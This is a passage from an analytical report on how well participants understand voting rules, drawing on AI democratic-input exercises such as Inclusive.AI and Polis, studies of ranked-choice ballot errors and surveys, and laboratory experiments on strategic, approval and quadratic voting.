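One statement came close to testing participants' understanding, though only by accident: "The decision process treats every user's input equally, regardless of their status." On a plain reading, this was true in the groups with equal tokens and false in the other two. The number of people in the unequal groups who agreed with it would have roughly indicated how many had missed the inequality. But Sharma and colleagues combined the statements into broader themes and did not report the answers to this one.

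The broader results suggest that many participants noticed how the tokens were distributed. In the American trial, people in the groups with equal tokens rated political equality 0.81 points higher. In the trial with 183 participants, people with equal tokens rated their worry about unexpected outcomes 0.97 points lower. If participants had known nothing about the distribution, the averages should have been about the same. These differences are the best evidence of rule comprehension in either trial, but they concern only who held the tokens, not how tokens became votes, and they don't show how many individuals understood.

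#### What participants wrote about quadratic voting

The two papers quote three participants who described how quadratic voting works. An American participant liked "the square thing" and correctly explained that someone else's larger number of tokens was "actually not the number that would apply rather square root".

A participant in the other trial was intrigued by being able to "assign a weighted value to each item" and called the vote one of the fairest they could recall. This person may have understood quadratic voting, but the description fits the simpler method just as well and doesn't mention that each extra vote on an item uses more of a voter's budget than the last. Another wrote that quadratic voting "allows the minority to receive points which increase the overall transparency". The method can help a small group with strong views, but it gives minorities no extra points and has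 no particular connection with transparency. The writer may have misunderstood the rule or had the right idea and expressed it badly.

Researchers choose quotations to illustrate themes, so one correct explanation out of three isn't a success rate. The themes in the American trial were mixed, with Democrats and independents describing the process as easy and intuitive, and some Republicans and independents worrying about its complexity. Sharma and colleagues caution that few people raised such points.

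#### An unclear comparison and missing tokens

The papers describe the simpler method differently. The text on the American trial mostly uses the term "weighted" voting, in which participants divide their tokens among the options, but the tables use "ranked" and the survey uses "weighted ranking". Sharma and colleagues describe the method in the 183-person trial as a simple preferential vote, like those in some national elections, but they also report the share of tokens that people gave to each option, which fits weighted voting better.

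Adding up tokens and counting first choices can produce different winners. Suppose three people have 100 tokens each. Two of them give 51 tokens to "more facts" and 49 to "speakers' emotions", and the third gives all 100 to emotions. If the organisers add up the tokens, emotions wins by 198 to 102. If they count first choices, facts wins by two to one. For about half the participants in these trials, it isn't clear which answer a comprehension check should have counted as right.

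The voting results also suggest that some participants left tokens unspent. If everyone had spent all their tokens, the average shares for the four options would add up to 100 percent. Among the first 102 participants in the larger trial, they add up to 90 and 84 percent in the two quadratic groups and 93 percent in both of the others. In the American trial, the totals are 92 and 97 percent for quadratic voting, and almost 100 and 97 percent for the simpler method. Participants who leave tokens unspent give up influence, so the gap could mean that some people didn't understand quadratic voting. It could also mean that they liked none of the options or never voted. With about 25 people in a group, one person who spent nothing would lower the total by about 4 points.

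The method did affect how people voted. Among the same 102 participants, quadratic voters gave about 11 percentage points less of their tokens to the option of using more information about the user. This could happen whether or not they understood the rule. Someone who cares about three options in the ratio 3:2:1 and wants her votes to reflect this would spend 50, 33 and 17 percent of her tokens under weighted voting. Under quadratic voting she would need to spend 64, 29 and 7 percent, because the number of tokens required rises with the square of the votes. If she overlooked the square and spent 50, 33 and 17 percent anyway, her votes would come out in the ratio 1.7:1.4:1, making her preferences look much weaker than they were. We can't tell from the averages in the papers which participants did this.

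#### What would happen to the votes

In the larger trial, participants rated the statement that their contributions would be used appropriately in designing a generative AI model 6.14 out of 7 on average. Neither paper reports that a developer changed a model because of the votes. If none did, many participants were wrong about how the result would be used, and the doubters understood it better. One doubter, writing about accessibility for blind people, was "skeptical though that developers will do the right thing". Several American participants had similar doubts. Such doubts could lower satisfaction scores, so an organiser who relied on those scores might see the better-informed participants as a problem.

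### What participants see on Polis

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 6.5 million votes from 119 Polis conversations, mostly on subjects other than AI. The data contain votes, statements and opinion groups but no answers to questions about the rule, so they can't show how often participants misunderstood it. They do help show what participants can learn from the screen and what the software does without their knowledge.

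In Gelauff's example, a participant sees a statement, the three buttons and a count of the remaining statements. A line at the top encourages people to vote on other people's statements, "the more the better", and a box below has advice on writing a good statement. The text on this screen doesn't explain how Polis scores statements.

The participant may also see a map, which Hypha's *Listening at Scale with Polis* describes from her point of view. After a few votes, she notices a blue dot that moves with each answer and settles inside one of several grey shapes. She clicks on the shape and finds statements that match her own views, then explores the other shapes. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, the groups are meant to help participants see where they stand and how people who think differently view the issue. A participant can learn this from the map without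 realising that the groups also affect which statements get the highest scores.

A participant may even pick up the wrong rule. After jackson-wxyz posted a complaint on GitHub, *Confused user experience with Polis*, a Polis developer explained that the "majority" statements shown to participants come from a simple majority of all voters. The developer recommended group-aware consensus, which appears in a separate report, to organisers as a better guide to common ground. The main reason for not highlighting this score to participants, the developer wrote, was that "it's a little harder to explain how it's computed".

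The developer's other reason was that the score sometimes favours statements with few votes. With two groups, a statement scores 0.73 when five people in each group vote on it and all support it. A statement scores only 0.71 when 100 people in each group vote on it and 85 support it, although there is far more evidence of its popularity.

Leaving out a complicated score makes the page simpler but can mislead attentive participants. A participant who explores the page finds a list chosen by majority rule and may reasonably conclude that the whole exercise works that way. If the organisers then select statements by group-aware consensus, she has misunderstood the rule because she paid attention, while a participant who ignored the list might have no belief about the rule.

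Some organisers show people the score. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a December 2024 trial in Taiwan in which a moderator presented a Polis report that highlighted the score. In that trial, 104 people voted online and 44 came to a workshop in Taipei a few days later. The researchers measured how closely people's answers matched the majority opinion and how much their views changed after discussion, but neither measure can show whether participants understood the score.

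#### Where the software differs from what people might assume

Some misunderstandings on Polis could come from the page's wording. In Gelauff's example, the screen has the line "Statements are displayed randomly", which most readers would take to mean that every statement has the same chance of appearing. That was true until January 2018, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. At other times, the software is designed to favour statements that people agree with. Of two otherwise identical statements with ten votes each, one that everybody agreed with is 121 times as likely to appear next as one that everybody disagreed with. A participant may therefore see mostly popular statements and conclude that people agree more than they do. Pressing "Disagree" also makes other people less likely to see the statement, which the wording gives her no reason to expect.

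Polis also records anyone who submits a statement as agreeing with it, and doesn't let them vote on it. Someone who submits a provocative statement to see others reject it is therefore recorded as agreeing with it. Gelauff tried to estimate how often the recorded vote was wrong by predicting each author's view from their earlier votes and other people's votes. There was enough data to do this for 6,980 statements, and for 1,289 of them (18.5 percent), Gelauff predicted that the author would disagree with their own statement.

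That figure is the closest the Polis data comes to measuring the gap between what participants meant and what the software recorded, but it is not a rate of misunderstanding. The predictions may often be wrong, and they were only slightly more favourable for people's own statements than for the next statement they voted on. Some people who wrote statements may also have known about the automatic vote and not minded it.

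Participants also don't learn whether the organisers accepted or rejected their statements during moderation. Gelauff found about 161,000 votes by ordinary participants on statements that organisers later rejected. Polis excludes these votes when it forms the opinion groups, so a participant who voted on several such statements had less influence than her number of votes would suggest.

#### Questions from people who use Polis

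The person who filed the GitHub complaint had set up a Polis conversation about housing in Palo Alto. At first, the map showed three opinion groups, which roughly matched the political camps he recognised, but two merged as more votes came in. He wanted to choose the number of groups himself. He also objected that Polis didn't explain what the map's two axes meant, and wrote that "we shouldn't have to guess".

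The developer replied that labelling the axes could be misleading, because a statement that helps explain one axis often relates to the other too. As for the number of groups, an organiser who could choose it might pick whichever number best suited the story they wanted to tell. Other organisers try to prevent confusion about the map. The University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation* tells readers that the axes don't stand for any particular comment or variable.

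A neighbour had meanwhile complained that the tool was divisive because it split people into two camps when their opinions formed a spectrum. The complaint had a basis, since Polis's method for choosing the number of groups starts at two and so can't put everyone in a single group.

The number of groups can also depend on the order in which votes arrive, because Polis begins each calculation from the results of the previous one. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes in 112 conversations, the number of groups changed in 42. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the consensus score can also vary significantly with the choice of groups. An organiser who finds the groups puzzling may therefore understand them well, and a clearer explanation would not make the groups more stable.

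Other questions do show that someone was unaware of a rule. *Polis Discussion*, a collection of notes about the tool, includes a question from a user who asked why 109 people had voted but only 49 appeared in groups. The answer was that the other 60 had not met the seven-vote minimum. More than half of the voters were therefore in no opinion group, and their votes did not count toward any score calculated from the groups. Since someone examining the results had to ask about this, probably few of the 60 excluded people knew.

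In the essay *Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, a facilitator describes another source of confusion, though without giving numbers. People often ask whether Polis finds the truth. The facilitator answers that it doesn't, but that it can find enough agreement for a group to move forward. Anyone who expects the truth has misunderstood what the result can be used for.

These questions come from people interested enough to look at the results and ask. Ordinary participants probably know less about the rule, but they may have fewer false beliefs about the map, since many may never look at it closely.

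User research on Polis has examined how people feel about its results. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which a nationally representative sample saw summaries produced by Polis and two other algorithms. Participants felt better represented by a summary from an algorithm based on social choice theory, the formal study of voting rules, than by the Polis summary. However, people can feel well represented by a summary without knowing how the software produced it.

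### What each exercise measured

| Exercise | Explanation available to participants | What researchers recorded | Closest evidence on understanding | Rate of rule misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 1,002 participants | Instructions, FAQ boxes and 21 example statements | Votes, statements and messages from the contact form | Confused pilot participants and out-of-scope statements, which concern the task and the use of the result | Not measured |
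| Inclusive.AI, 183 participants | Details on the voting page and an optional AI agent | Token allocations, ratings and comments | Less worry about unexpected outcomes when tokens were equal; two unclear remarks about quadratic voting | None reported |
| Inclusive.AI, 114 American participants | A two-minute video about the task and the app | Token allocations, ratings and comments | Higher ratings of political equality when tokens were equal; one correct remark about the square root | Not measured |
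| Polis, 119 conversations | Short text on the voting screen and a map of opinion groups | Votes, statements and opinion groups | Authors' predicted views conflicted with their automatic "agree" votes on 18.5 percent of the statements analysed | Not measured |

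## What elections show about voters' understanding

Public elections can provide some of the evidence that the AI exercises lack. Researchers have interviewed thousands of voters about how well they understood a new voting method, and have checked millions of ballots for mistakes. Much of the recent American work concerns ranked-choice voting, which Maine, Alaska and a number of cities use.

Suppose 100 people rank three candidates. Ana gets 40 first choices, Ben 35 and Carla 25, so nobody has a majority. Officials eliminate Carla and look at the second choices of her 25 supporters: 18 chose Ben, 4 chose Ana and 3 ranked nobody else. Ben wins by 53 votes to 44. A voter can complete the ballot knowing only that the first column is for her favourite and the next is for her second choice. To understand the rule, she also needs to know that her second choice counts only after her favourite has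 been eliminated, so naming one can't hurt her favourite.

### What voters say they understand

Donovan, Tolbert and Gracey (2019), in *Self-Reported Understanding of Ranked-Choice Voting*, surveyed 2,189 California voters just after the November 2014 election. Four cities with ranked-choice voting accounted for 1,220 of them, and the other 969 lived in similar cities with plurality voting, where people mark one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. Interviewers asked, "how easy was it to understand the voting instructions?" In the ranked-choice cities, 61 percent answered "very easy", compared with 73 percent in the plurality cities.

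That question is about the task. The instructions told voters to mark their favourite in the first column and a different candidate in each of the next two, and a voter could find this very easy without knowing how her second and third choices would be used. Another question, "How well do you think you understand ranked-choice voting?", could refer to the task, the rule or both. Of the voters who used the method, 22 percent said "extremely well", 32 percent "very well", 33 percent "somewhat well" and 13 percent "not at all well".

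The answers to such questions depend partly on what the interviewer calls the rule. In the plurality cities, 14 percent said they understood "plurality voting" not at all well. When interviewers asked about "winner-take-all voting rules", which is much the same thing, only 10 percent of all respondents gave that answer. Many of the 14 percent probably didn't recognise the word "plurality", since the rule itself is simple: whoever gets the most votes wins. New America's *The Voting Experience*, a review of research on ranked-choice voting, compares the 13 percent for ranked-choice voting with the 10 percent for winner-take-all and concludes that people understand plurality voting better. Comparing it with the 14 percent for "plurality voting" reverses the order.

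Surveys elsewhere have also mostly found high figures. The table draws on New America's review, Donovan and colleagues, the abstracts in Ballotpedia's *Academic studies on ranked-choice voting (RCV)*, and a 2024 poll described in the City of Portland's *Exit Poll* (2024).

| Place and year | What voters were asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2004 | Understanding ranked-choice voting | 86% "fairly well" or "perfectly well" |
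| Minneapolis, 2009 | Understanding the rules of ranked-choice voting | 90% "fairly well" or "perfectly well" |
| Four California cities, 2014 | Understanding the voting instructions | 88% "somewhat easy" or "very easy" |
| Four California cities, 2014 | Understanding ranked-choice voting | 87% at least "somewhat well"; 54% "very well" or "extremely well" |
| New York, 2021 | Understanding ranked-choice voting | 96.5% at least somewhat well; 79% very or extremely well |
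| Utah, 2021 and 2023 | Using ranked-choice voting | More than 75% found it easy |
| Portland, Oregon, 2024 | Filling out the ballot | 91% at least somewhat well |

Much depends on whether "somewhat well" counts as understanding. In the California cities, including it raises the share from 54 to 87 percent.

The Portland poll of 1,658 voters also asked whether people understood the voting rules. The city was using ranked-choice voting for the first time, and each of its four districts elected three council members at once. In District 1, the city's outer east side, 89 percent of voters said they understood how to fill out the ballot, but fewer said they understood the rules. According to Griffiths (2024), in *9-in-10 Portlanders Understood How to Fill Out Their Ranked Choice Ballot*, 74 percent of the district's voters said they understood how officials counted ranked ballots, and 63 percent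 said they at least somewhat understood electing three people in one race, compared with 74 percent across the city.

Axios' *Some voters opt out of Portland's first ranked-choice election* (2024) reported that an average of 20 percent of voters left the council race blank. Willamette Week's *Vast majority of Portland voters understood ranked choice voting, city study says* (2024) took the poll's 91 percent figure to mean that, whatever their reasons, these voters weren't confused about how the method worked. But that figure was about filling out the ballot, and about a quarter of voters did not say they even somewhat understood how one race could elect three people. The blanks don't prove confusion either, because more than a dozen people were running in each district and some voters may not have had time to read about them. Multnomah County, which includes most of Portland, later published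 tables of how people had marked their ballots but did not analyse why.

### What voters know when someone checks

A few survey questions have right answers. Griffiths reports that in the Portland poll, 58 percent of voters understood that three people would represent their district, and nearly half believed that ranking candidates diluted their vote. He doesn't make clear whether these figures cover the whole city or only District 1.

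Voters who think that listing more candidates dilutes their support for the ones higher up misunderstand the rule. In a three-seat race, a candidate needs just over a quarter of the votes to win. A ballot stays with the voter's first choice until that candidate wins or is eliminated. The vote, or whatever part of it a winner did not need, moves to the next choice only after that.

A voter who fears that ranking other candidates will dilute her support for her favorite may rank only one. If that candidate is eliminated, her ballot doesn't count in later rounds, although she filled it in correctly and may have told a pollster that she understood it very well. In an exit poll of New York's 2021 mayoral primary, 11 percent of voters had ranked only one candidate. Some presumably liked nobody else or knew nothing about the others, so this isn't a rate of misunderstanding. But a count of ballot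 errors would miss those who did misunderstand, because a ballot ranking one candidate is valid.

In Germany and New Zealand, each voter has one vote for a local candidate and another for a party, and the party vote largely determines each party's share of seats in parliament. Germans call the party vote the second vote, which makes it sound less important. Surveys have therefore asked them which of the two votes is crucial for allocating seats.

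Voters who give both votes to the same party lose nothing by misunderstanding which vote decides the seats. The mistake can hurt those who want to split their votes between two parties. A voter who thinks the first vote decides the seats may give it to her favourite party's candidate and give the second to a smaller ally. Her favourite then loses the vote that counts towards its share of seats. Survey data suggest that people in the two countries have similar knowledge of their electoral systems, and provide no evidence that ignorance of the system influences how people vote. However, a comparison across all voters could miss an effect limited to those who split their votes.

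General civic knowledge is often poor as well. In 2020 the think tank The New Zealand Initiative surveyed New Zealanders on the basics of their democracy, and many gave wrong answers. Newshub's *Many Kiwis unable to answer basic New Zealand civics questions, study finds* (2020) reported that the think tank's chief economist, Eric Crampton, was less surprised by this than by policy generally turning out decently "despite substantial proportions of the electorate having very little knowledge". He was judging government as a whole, so his remark doesn't show what effect misunderstanding the voting system has on its own.

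### Marking errors and rejected ballots

In the largest study of mistakes on ranked ballots, Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley examined 3.09 million ballots from 165 races in Alaska, Maine, San Francisco and New York City (*Political Behavior*, 2025). In a typical race, 4.8 percent of voters marked the ballot improperly.

Officials still counted most ballots with an improper mark. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Study* (2024) reports that they rejected only 9.8 percent of them. They rejected 0.35 percent of all ballots in the first round of counting and 0.53 percent by the last round. The same elections can therefore have an error rate of about 1 in 20 and a rejection rate of about 1 in 200.

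How much a mistake mattered depended on its type. Parry and Kidd, in *Deficiencies in Recent Research on Ranked Choice Voting Ballot Error Rates*, a report for the Mathematics and Democracy Institute that criticises the study, give its breakdown:

| Mistake | What the voter did | Share of all ballots | Share of these that officials rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | Left a ranking blank but used a later one | 2.0% | 5.8% |
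| Overranking | Gave one candidate several rankings | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Overvote | Gave several candidates the same ranking | 0.6% | 65.8% |

If a voter ranks more than one candidate first (an overvote), officials can't tell whom she preferred. An overvote for third place matters only if her first two choices are eliminated. If a voter skips a ranking, officials can still count the ballot by moving to the next one. If she ranks the same candidate first, second and third, officials can count the first ranking and ignore the rest.

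Whether officials do so depends on local law. *The Instant Runoff Voting Patchwork* (2025), an essay on the University of Pennsylvania Law Review's website, points out that jurisdictions differ in how they handle marking errors and how many candidates they let voters rank, and that these differences affect the share of ballots they disqualify. Two cities whose voters made identical mistakes could therefore report different rejection rates.

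#### The dispute over what counts as an error

Parry and Kidd argue that a mark is a meaningful error only if it makes a ballot impossible to process, so skips and overrankings shouldn't count as errors. They also object that Pettigrew and Radley treated skips as signs of misunderstanding but overrankings mostly as political expression, although neither gives the voter any advantage.

Their test is sensible for deciding which ballots to count, but it can't identify misunderstanding. A voter who ranks Ana first, second and third may want to show that nobody else will do, or she may believe that this gives Ana three votes. Officials can process the ballot either way. A skipped ranking can raise a similar problem. In Parry and Kidd's example, a voter in a five-candidate race ranks B first, D second and A fifth, and officials treat A as her third choice. If she meant that A was the worst of the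 five, her vote could eventually help A.

Any error count therefore includes some people who understood the rule and leaves out others who didn't. It also depends on the equipment. A web form could prevent overvotes by refusing to accept two first choices, but someone who thought she should rank all her favourites first would still not know how the rankings are counted.

The two sides also disagree about how to compare ranked ballots with ordinary ones. Pettigrew and Radley found that officials were about ten times as likely to reject a vote in a ranked race as in an unranked one. A spokesman for FairVote Action, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, objected that this equates overvotes in later rounds with errors in single-choice elections. That can explain only part of the gap. By Parry and Kidd's figures, officials rejected 0.04 percent of votes in unranked races, so the 0.35 percent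 rejected in the first round of ranked races is still almost nine times as high. Pettigrew told the newspaper that comparing only first choices gave a ratio of between five and ten.

Parry and Kidd reply that a rate ten times as high is still low, since the difference between 0.04 and 0.53 percent is about 5 votes in 1,000. They add that ranked-choice voting lets an average of 17 percent more votes affect the contest between the final two candidates. Both points bear on whether a city should adopt the method, but they don't show that voters understand it.

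A stronger criticism is that ranked and unranked races differ in their candidates, publicity and importance as well as in their ballots, so the ballot may not explain the whole difference.

#### A ballot experiment with a different result

Maloy and Ward (2021), in *The Impact of Input Rules and Ballot Options on Voting Error*, avoided this problem by assigning ballots at random. In the days before the "Super Tuesday" presidential primaries of March 2020, they had more than 6,000 people in Colorado, Tennessee, Texas and Virginia vote online in an imaginary presidential election. Each person received a ballot with six or eight candidates and instructions to choose one, rank them or grade them. The software did not warn people who broke the instructions.

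People were more likely to mismark a ranked ballot than a single-choice ballot, and with eight candidates the difference was 11 percentage points. But ranked ballots were no more likely to be void, meaning that officials could not have counted them at all.

The experiment's results match Pettigrew and Radley's finding that ranking leads to more marking errors. The experiment may exaggerate the increase, because the ranked ballot had only six ranks for eight candidates. Someone who disliked two candidates equally may have ranked both sixth, which broke the instructions.

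The two studies differ on uncountable votes, probably mainly because single-choice ballots were void far more often in the experiment than in the real elections. Officials rejected only 0.04 percent of single-choice votes in the elections, while Maloy and Ward's regression results imply that roughly 5 percent were void in the experiment. Participants filled in the experiment's online survey for a small payment, and nothing depended on the result. If careless clicking caused most of the void votes, it would have spoiled both kinds of ballot and hidden a small difference between them.

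The sample was also too small to detect the difference found in real elections. About 2,100 people used each kind of ballot. With 1 vote in 20 void, chance alone could easily produce a gap of one percentage point between the groups, while the gap in first-round rejections that Pettigrew and Radley found was about 0.3 points. The experiment makes a large increase in void votes unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one.

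FairVote, which advocates ranked-choice voting, covered the experiment in Bartola's *Ranked Choice Voting Reduces Ballot Errors and Inequities, New Study Shows*. The article reports that ranked ballots had a lower rate of void votes but leaves out the increase in mismarked ones. It also puts the rate of void ranked ballots in real elections at "about 0.02%, or about two in a thousand", but two in a thousand is 0.2 percent.

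#### Why some studies found no increase

Earlier studies of American cities often found that ranked-choice voting made little difference to errors, but many of them counted residual votes, which include blank ballots as well as invalid ones. The residual rate can stay the same while errors rise if a more interesting race leads fewer people to leave it blank. It can also fall for unrelated reasons. In one of Maine's congressional districts, residual votes dropped from 3.6 percent in 2016 to 2.3 percent in 2018, when the state first used ranked-choice voting for the seat. Maloy and Ward attribute the higher figure in 2016 almost entirely to people who voted only for president.

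Counts of final ballots also miss mistakes that voters corrected. In Minneapolis, voters who noticed an error could exchange their ballot for a new one. The share of ballots exchanged rose from 1 percent in 2005, under plurality voting, to 4 percent in 2013, under ranked-choice voting, according to research described by New America. Over the same period, the city's residual vote rate didn't change significantly.

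The increase in rejected ballots was clearer in Scotland, where their share rose from 0.8 to 1.8 percent when the country introduced ranked ballots for council elections in 2007. The same reform replaced districts that elected one councillor with districts that elected several, so ranking may not have caused the whole increase.

### Who makes mistakes

An overall error rate can hide differences between groups. In *More Choices, More Problems?*, Cormack (2023) studied overvotes in New York City's first ranked-choice mayoral primary, held in 2021. Across the city's 65 state assembly districts, an average of 1.2 percent of ballots had an overvote that could void them. This was lower than the share of ballots voided in her two comparison elections, 1.8 percent in 2017 and 1.4 percent in 2013.

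The errors were unevenly distributed, however. In 2021, districts with fewer college graduates tended to have more voidable ballots. The correlation between the share of graduates and the share of voidable ballots was −0.73, compared with only 0.18 in 2017. Cormack estimated that 1.5 percent of ballots would be voidable in a district where 16 percent of adults had a degree, against 0.9 percent where 25 percent did. Districts with lower incomes or more Black or Hispanic residents also had more voidable ballots in 2021, but the share of white residents made no significant difference once she accounted for education and income.

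The contrast with earlier elections may come partly from the data, since the 2021 records identify overvotes while the older ones count votes that went unrecorded because of any error. The 2021 race was also more crowded and competitive, as Parry and Kidd point out, and the 2013 election was a general election, not a primary. Cormack's own regression, which considers education, income and race together, finds that higher-income districts had fewer voided ballots in 2013 as well. The claim that ranked-choice voting created the inequality therefore seems too strong, though the link with education in 2021 is hard to dismiss.

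These figures are also for districts of about 130,000 people, so they don't show which residents made the mistakes. Ballots are secret, so researchers can't usually match a real ballot to a voter's age, race or education. The same limitation applies to Pettigrew and Radley's finding that errors were more common in areas with more racial minorities, lower incomes and less education.

#### Race

Surveys, unlike secret ballots, can link answers to individual voters. In a survey by Donovan and colleagues, 80 percent of white voters and 65 percent of other voters in cities with plurality voting found the instructions very easy. In cities with ranked-choice voting, the figures were 62 and 60 percent. The racial gap was much smaller there, mainly because far fewer white voters found the instructions very easy. Organisers who looked only at the gap would miss that both groups found ranking harder.

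In Portland, 86 percent of voters of colour said they understood how to fill out the ballot, close to the 91 percent for all voters, but only 48 percent said they understood it "very well". In the Super Tuesday experiment, which recorded individuals' actual mistakes, Black participants were more likely to mismark their ballots but not significantly more likely to cast void ones. No Black candidate remained in the race by then, and Maloy and Ward note that earlier research had linked the absence of Black candidates to more errors by Black voters on ordinary ballots.

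#### Age

Older voters report the most difficulty. Donovan and colleagues estimated that a 75-year-old had an 81 percent chance of finding the instructions very easy in a plurality city, but a 57 percent chance in a ranked-choice city. In New York's 2021 exit poll, almost 5 percent of voters aged 65 or over said they didn't understand ranked-choice voting at all well, compared with 1 percent of those under 30.

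Studies of how older people fill out the ballot often find the opposite. In the Super Tuesday experiment, older participants made fewer mistakes of both kinds. New America also describes a survey by Joseph Coll of likely voters in the 2020 Democratic primaries, in which older people reported more difficulty but were more likely to complete their ballots correctly. Perhaps they read the instructions more carefully and noticed how much there was to understand. Evidence from real elections is less consistent. One study of San Francisco found more overvotes in precincts with more residents over 65, and another found no such pattern.

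If organisers directed all their help to the people who reported the most difficulty, they could miss many of those making the mistakes.

### What happens after several elections

New York used ranked-choice voting in a mayoral primary again in 2025. Cormack's follow-up, *More Chances, Fewer Problems?* (2026), found that the share of voided ballots had fallen substantially since 2021. Districts with lower levels of education still had more errors, but the link between education and errors was weaker. These results are what we would expect if voters were learning, but the two elections had different candidates and partly different electorates, so comparing them can't show that practice caused the whole improvement.

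San Francisco's history is similar. Overvotes became less common over its first three years of ranked-choice elections. In 2004 Black and Latino voters were less likely than others to say they understood the method, but by 2005 that difference had disappeared. Voters were also more likely to rank three candidates in precincts using the method for the second time than in those using it for the first. But a later study of elections up to 2011 found more disqualifying overvotes in precincts with more Black, Latino, foreign-born or poorer residents.

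Pettigrew and Radley doubted that experience necessarily reduces errors, because Alaska's voters made fewer mistakes in their first two ranked-choice elections than San Francisco's did after more than a decade of using the system. Parry and Kidd replied that the two electorates differ in too many other ways. They suggested comparing early and later elections of the same kind in one place, as Cormack's follow-up does.

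Such practice may teach voters only how to fill in the ballot. When a scanner rejects a ballot with two first choices, voters learn not to mark two, but they don't learn whether a second choice can hurt their first. They could go on believing that it can for years without ever spoiling a ballot.

Long experience with a voting system doesn't eliminate invalid ballots. Maloy and Ward report that in Ireland, where people have ranked candidates for about a century, around 1 percent of votes are still blank or invalid.

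## What experiments show about less familiar voting rules

Election researchers can count mismarked ballots, but they don't know what each voter wanted, so they can't tell when a valid ballot worked against the voter. Experimenters avoid this problem by paying participants according to who wins. They then know which result each participant should prefer and can check whether that person's vote helped bring it about.

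### Elections with assigned preferences

Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, held experimental elections with 734 students in Lille, Montreal and Paris. Five candidates had fixed positions on a line from 0 to 20: A at 1, B at 6, C at 10, D at 14 and E at 19. Each student drew a position on the same line and stood to earn 20 euros or Canadian dollars, minus the distance between her position and the winner's. A student at 11 would earn 19 if C won and 10 if A won.

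Most groups had 21 members and the rest had about 63. Every group held four elections under one-round plurality voting and four under two-round voting, where the top two candidates advance to a run-off. Some groups then held four more elections, either under approval voting, where people vote for as many candidates as they like, or under the single transferable vote, which works like ranked-choice voting when there is one winner. The researchers announced the scores after each election.

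Students made some mistakes in the run-offs even though the right choice was obvious. With two candidates left, a student could do no better than vote for the one who would pay her more. Of 2,936 run-off votes, 94 percent were correct, 5 percent were incorrect and 1 percent were spoiled. The incorrect votes followed no pattern and did not come from particular people, so Van der Straeten and colleagues treated them as noise. If 1 answer in 20 makes no sense in a value elicitation, participants may be making the same kind of mistake.

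In the other elections, the best vote depended on what everyone else did. The researchers compared the students' votes with the predictions of simple models. A sincere voter picks the nearest candidate. A strategic voter picks the candidate who gives her the highest expected payment, given how the others are voting. A third kind of voter habitually picks the nearest of the three leading candidates without further thought.

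| Rule | Model | Correct predictions, first election | Correct predictions, fourth election |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-round | Sincere | 69% | 45% |
| One-round | Strategic | 54% | 87% |
| Two-round (first round) | Sincere | 74% | 55% |
| Two-round (first round) | Strategic | 54% | 63% |
| Two-round (first round) | Nearest of the top three | 64% | 76% |
| Approval | Strategic | 87% | 87% |
| Single transferable vote | Sincere | 96% | 89% |

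The rows for approval voting and the single transferable vote count smaller decisions, such as whether to approve one candidate or which of two to rank higher, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the others.

Under one-round voting, students learned within four elections to abandon candidates who had no chance, but two-round voting was harder. For example, a student at position 7 earns 19 if B wins, 17 if C wins and 13 if D wins. If C reaches the run-off, C will win it, and she gets 17. If B faces D, each has an even chance, so she can expect (19 + 13) ÷ 2 = 16. She should therefore vote for C in the first round, although she prefers B. Moderate voters who faced a dilemma like this in two-round elections made the strategic choice only 17 times out of 91.

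Most of the students probably never worked out the better vote. The habit of backing the nearest of the top three candidates fits their votes well and requires no thought about the run-off. Some students may have worked out the better vote and still preferred to support their own candidate. Caution and generosity can't explain their choice, because C was also the safe option and the average student earned more when C won.

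Under the single transferable vote, students mostly ranked the candidates in order of distance. Organisers of an AI exercise would want such rankings, but they don't show that the students understood how votes transfer, because someone who understood the rule and saw no way to exploit it would submit the same ballot as someone who just listed her favourites. Van der Straeten and colleagues did not work out the best strategic ballot either, and called the problem "a mathematical puzzle".

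With these honest rankings, the centrist, C, won none of the 16 elections under the single transferable vote, even though C would have beaten any other candidate head to head and won 79 percent of the approval elections. In a group of 21, C was the nearest candidate for only three students and tied for nearest for two more. Once A and E were eliminated, their supporters' votes moved to B and D, giving each at least 8 votes against at most 5 for C. A participant who expects a ranking exercise to favor a compromise acceptable to everyone may be wrong about the rule even though her ranking accurately reflects her preferences.

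#### Approval ballots outside the laboratory

Approval voting may be harder for newcomers than it looks in the table. From the first approval election, 87 percent of the students' decisions matched a simple strategy of approving everyone they preferred to the likely winner. But the students had already taken part in eight elections under other rules, and a researcher had explained approval voting to them.

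People can struggle when they have only the ballot to guide them. Center for Civic Design's *Ballot design for PR* (2025) describes American participants trying out ballots for proportional representation. One ballot included both an instruction to vote for as many candidates as they approved of and a statement that three would be elected. Participants often thought this meant they had three votes. One woman told her mother that marking more than three would probably disqualify the ballot. People used their past experience of elections to reconcile the two pieces of information, then voted without understanding them.

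Someone who makes this mistake and approves of five candidates will mark only three, casting a valid ballot that leaves out two candidates she wanted to help. In another round of the same project, the Center for Civic Design's *Ballot design research* (2025), a participant looking at an approval ballot asked, "Does an X remove a vote for someone?" These remarks come from a design study and don't establish an error rate, but they show what kinds of false belief a simple-looking ballot can produce.

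### Buying votes with credits

Quadratic voting demands more of people, because they have to express their opinions by buying votes with credits. The largest comparison with an ordinary survey is *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017). It randomly assigned Americans to rate ten policy proposals on a seven-point scale, vote on them quadratically, or do both in turn. Between 1,048 and 1,095 people completed each version. The quadratic voters watched a 90-second introduction and had 100 credits to spend.

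Participants coped well by the usual measures of a survey. Of those who qualified, 65 percent finished the quadratic version and 68 percent finished the rating scale. Voting took an average of 132 seconds in the quadratic version and 102 seconds with the rating scale, and people rated the experience 7.9 and 8.5 out of 10, respectively. But the study reports no comprehension test, and these figures could be the same even if many people didn't understand the purpose of the squaring, because they could complete the survey by adding votes and watching their balance fall.

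Quadratic voters also revised their answers about five times each, while people using the rating scale did so once. Quarfoot and colleagues take this as a sign of thoughtfulness, but some of the changes may have been people using up credits they had left at the end. That would explain why, on average, 3.5 of the five changes made a vote stronger.

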